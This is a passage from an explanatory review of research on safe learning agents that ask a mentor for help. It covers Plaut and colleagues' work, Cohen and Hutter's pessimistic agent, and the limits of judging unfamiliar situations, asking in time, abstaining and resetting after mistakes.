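Unlike Plaut and colleagues' agent, this one deliberately takes actions that its teacher never took. This let it fly much better than the baseline policy, but also caused it to crash sometimes. No theorem bounds the number of crashes. When the starting policy crashed occasionally, the agent crashed more often but still learned to fly well, but when the starting policy crashed on nearly every flight, the agent improved only to a poor level and got stuck there.

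### Fallible mentors

An agent that does as well as its mentor also takes on the mentor's risk, which adds up over many rounds even if it is small in each. Plaut and colleagues reply that a high-stakes system should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such mentor exists, it may be better not to build the system.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, warn that a supervisor may fail to recognise that a sequence of actions leads to disaster, even if they would never take it themselves. Their agent considers the most probable models of the world, enough to cover, say, 95 per cent of its belief, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across them. The agent itself hands the decision to the mentor when the mentor seems likely to do sufficiently better, so it does not rely on the mentor to intervene.

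"Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism" proves that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, never be the first to cause a given kind of event. Either the mentor causes it first or it never happens. The designers don't have to describe the event in advance, which helps when nobody has thought of the danger. But the theorem applies to harmful and welcome events alike, so the same caution could keep the agent from being the first to do something useful. In general, the agent also needs more computation than any real computer could perform.

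### Familiar-looking dangers

Distance is a good warning only if similar-looking situations carry similar risks. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, one 3 millimetres wide and the other 3.1. If the risk of cancer jumped at 3 millimetres, an agent that compared only sizes would treat the spots as nearly the same. Suppose the wrong treatment adds a risk of 0.5 on one side of the jump and none on the other. Then L, the limit on how much risk each millimetre of difference can add, would have to be at least 5 per millimetre. To keep the added risk below 0.01, the agent could rely only on spots within 0.002 millimetres of the new one, so it would have to ask the mentor about nearly every patient.

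They answer that a better description of the two spots would place them far apart. The agent does not need to know this description, but it needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a situation is. They note that detecting unfamiliar inputs reliably is still a major open problem.

The world can also change while situations look the same to the agent. García and Fernández trained an agent to park a simulated car and then tripled the random noise in its steering. The agent added no noise of its own and used the stored actions wherever it recognised the situation, yet it kept hitting the wall. Cohen and Hutter similarly point out that an action that was safe when the mentor took it may no longer be safe.

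### No time to ask and nothing safe to do

The theory of Plaut and colleagues assumes that the mentor's answer arrives before the agent has to act. The car from the first example, 25 metres from the wall at 15 metres per second, needs 22.5 metres to stop, so it can still stop if it brakes at once. If it holds its speed for one second while it waits for an answer, it will be 10 metres from the wall and unable to stop in time. To get an answer soon enough, the agent would have to ask earlier, while the road still looked familiar.

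Abstaining has the same difficulty. Liaw and Plaut assume that doing nothing is always safe. This may be true for a program that recommends treatments, but it isn't for a moving car or a surgical robot in the middle of an operation.

A mentor can also help after a mistake. In *When to Ask for Help*, the agent calls a supervisor who puts it back in a starting state, for instance after a robot arm has pushed an object out of its reach. This works only for harm that a person can repair. To avoid worse harm, an agent without a mentor has to learn from smaller accidents, as people become more careful about what they eat after bad food poisoning. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues suggests this for future research, since its model does not include such warnings.
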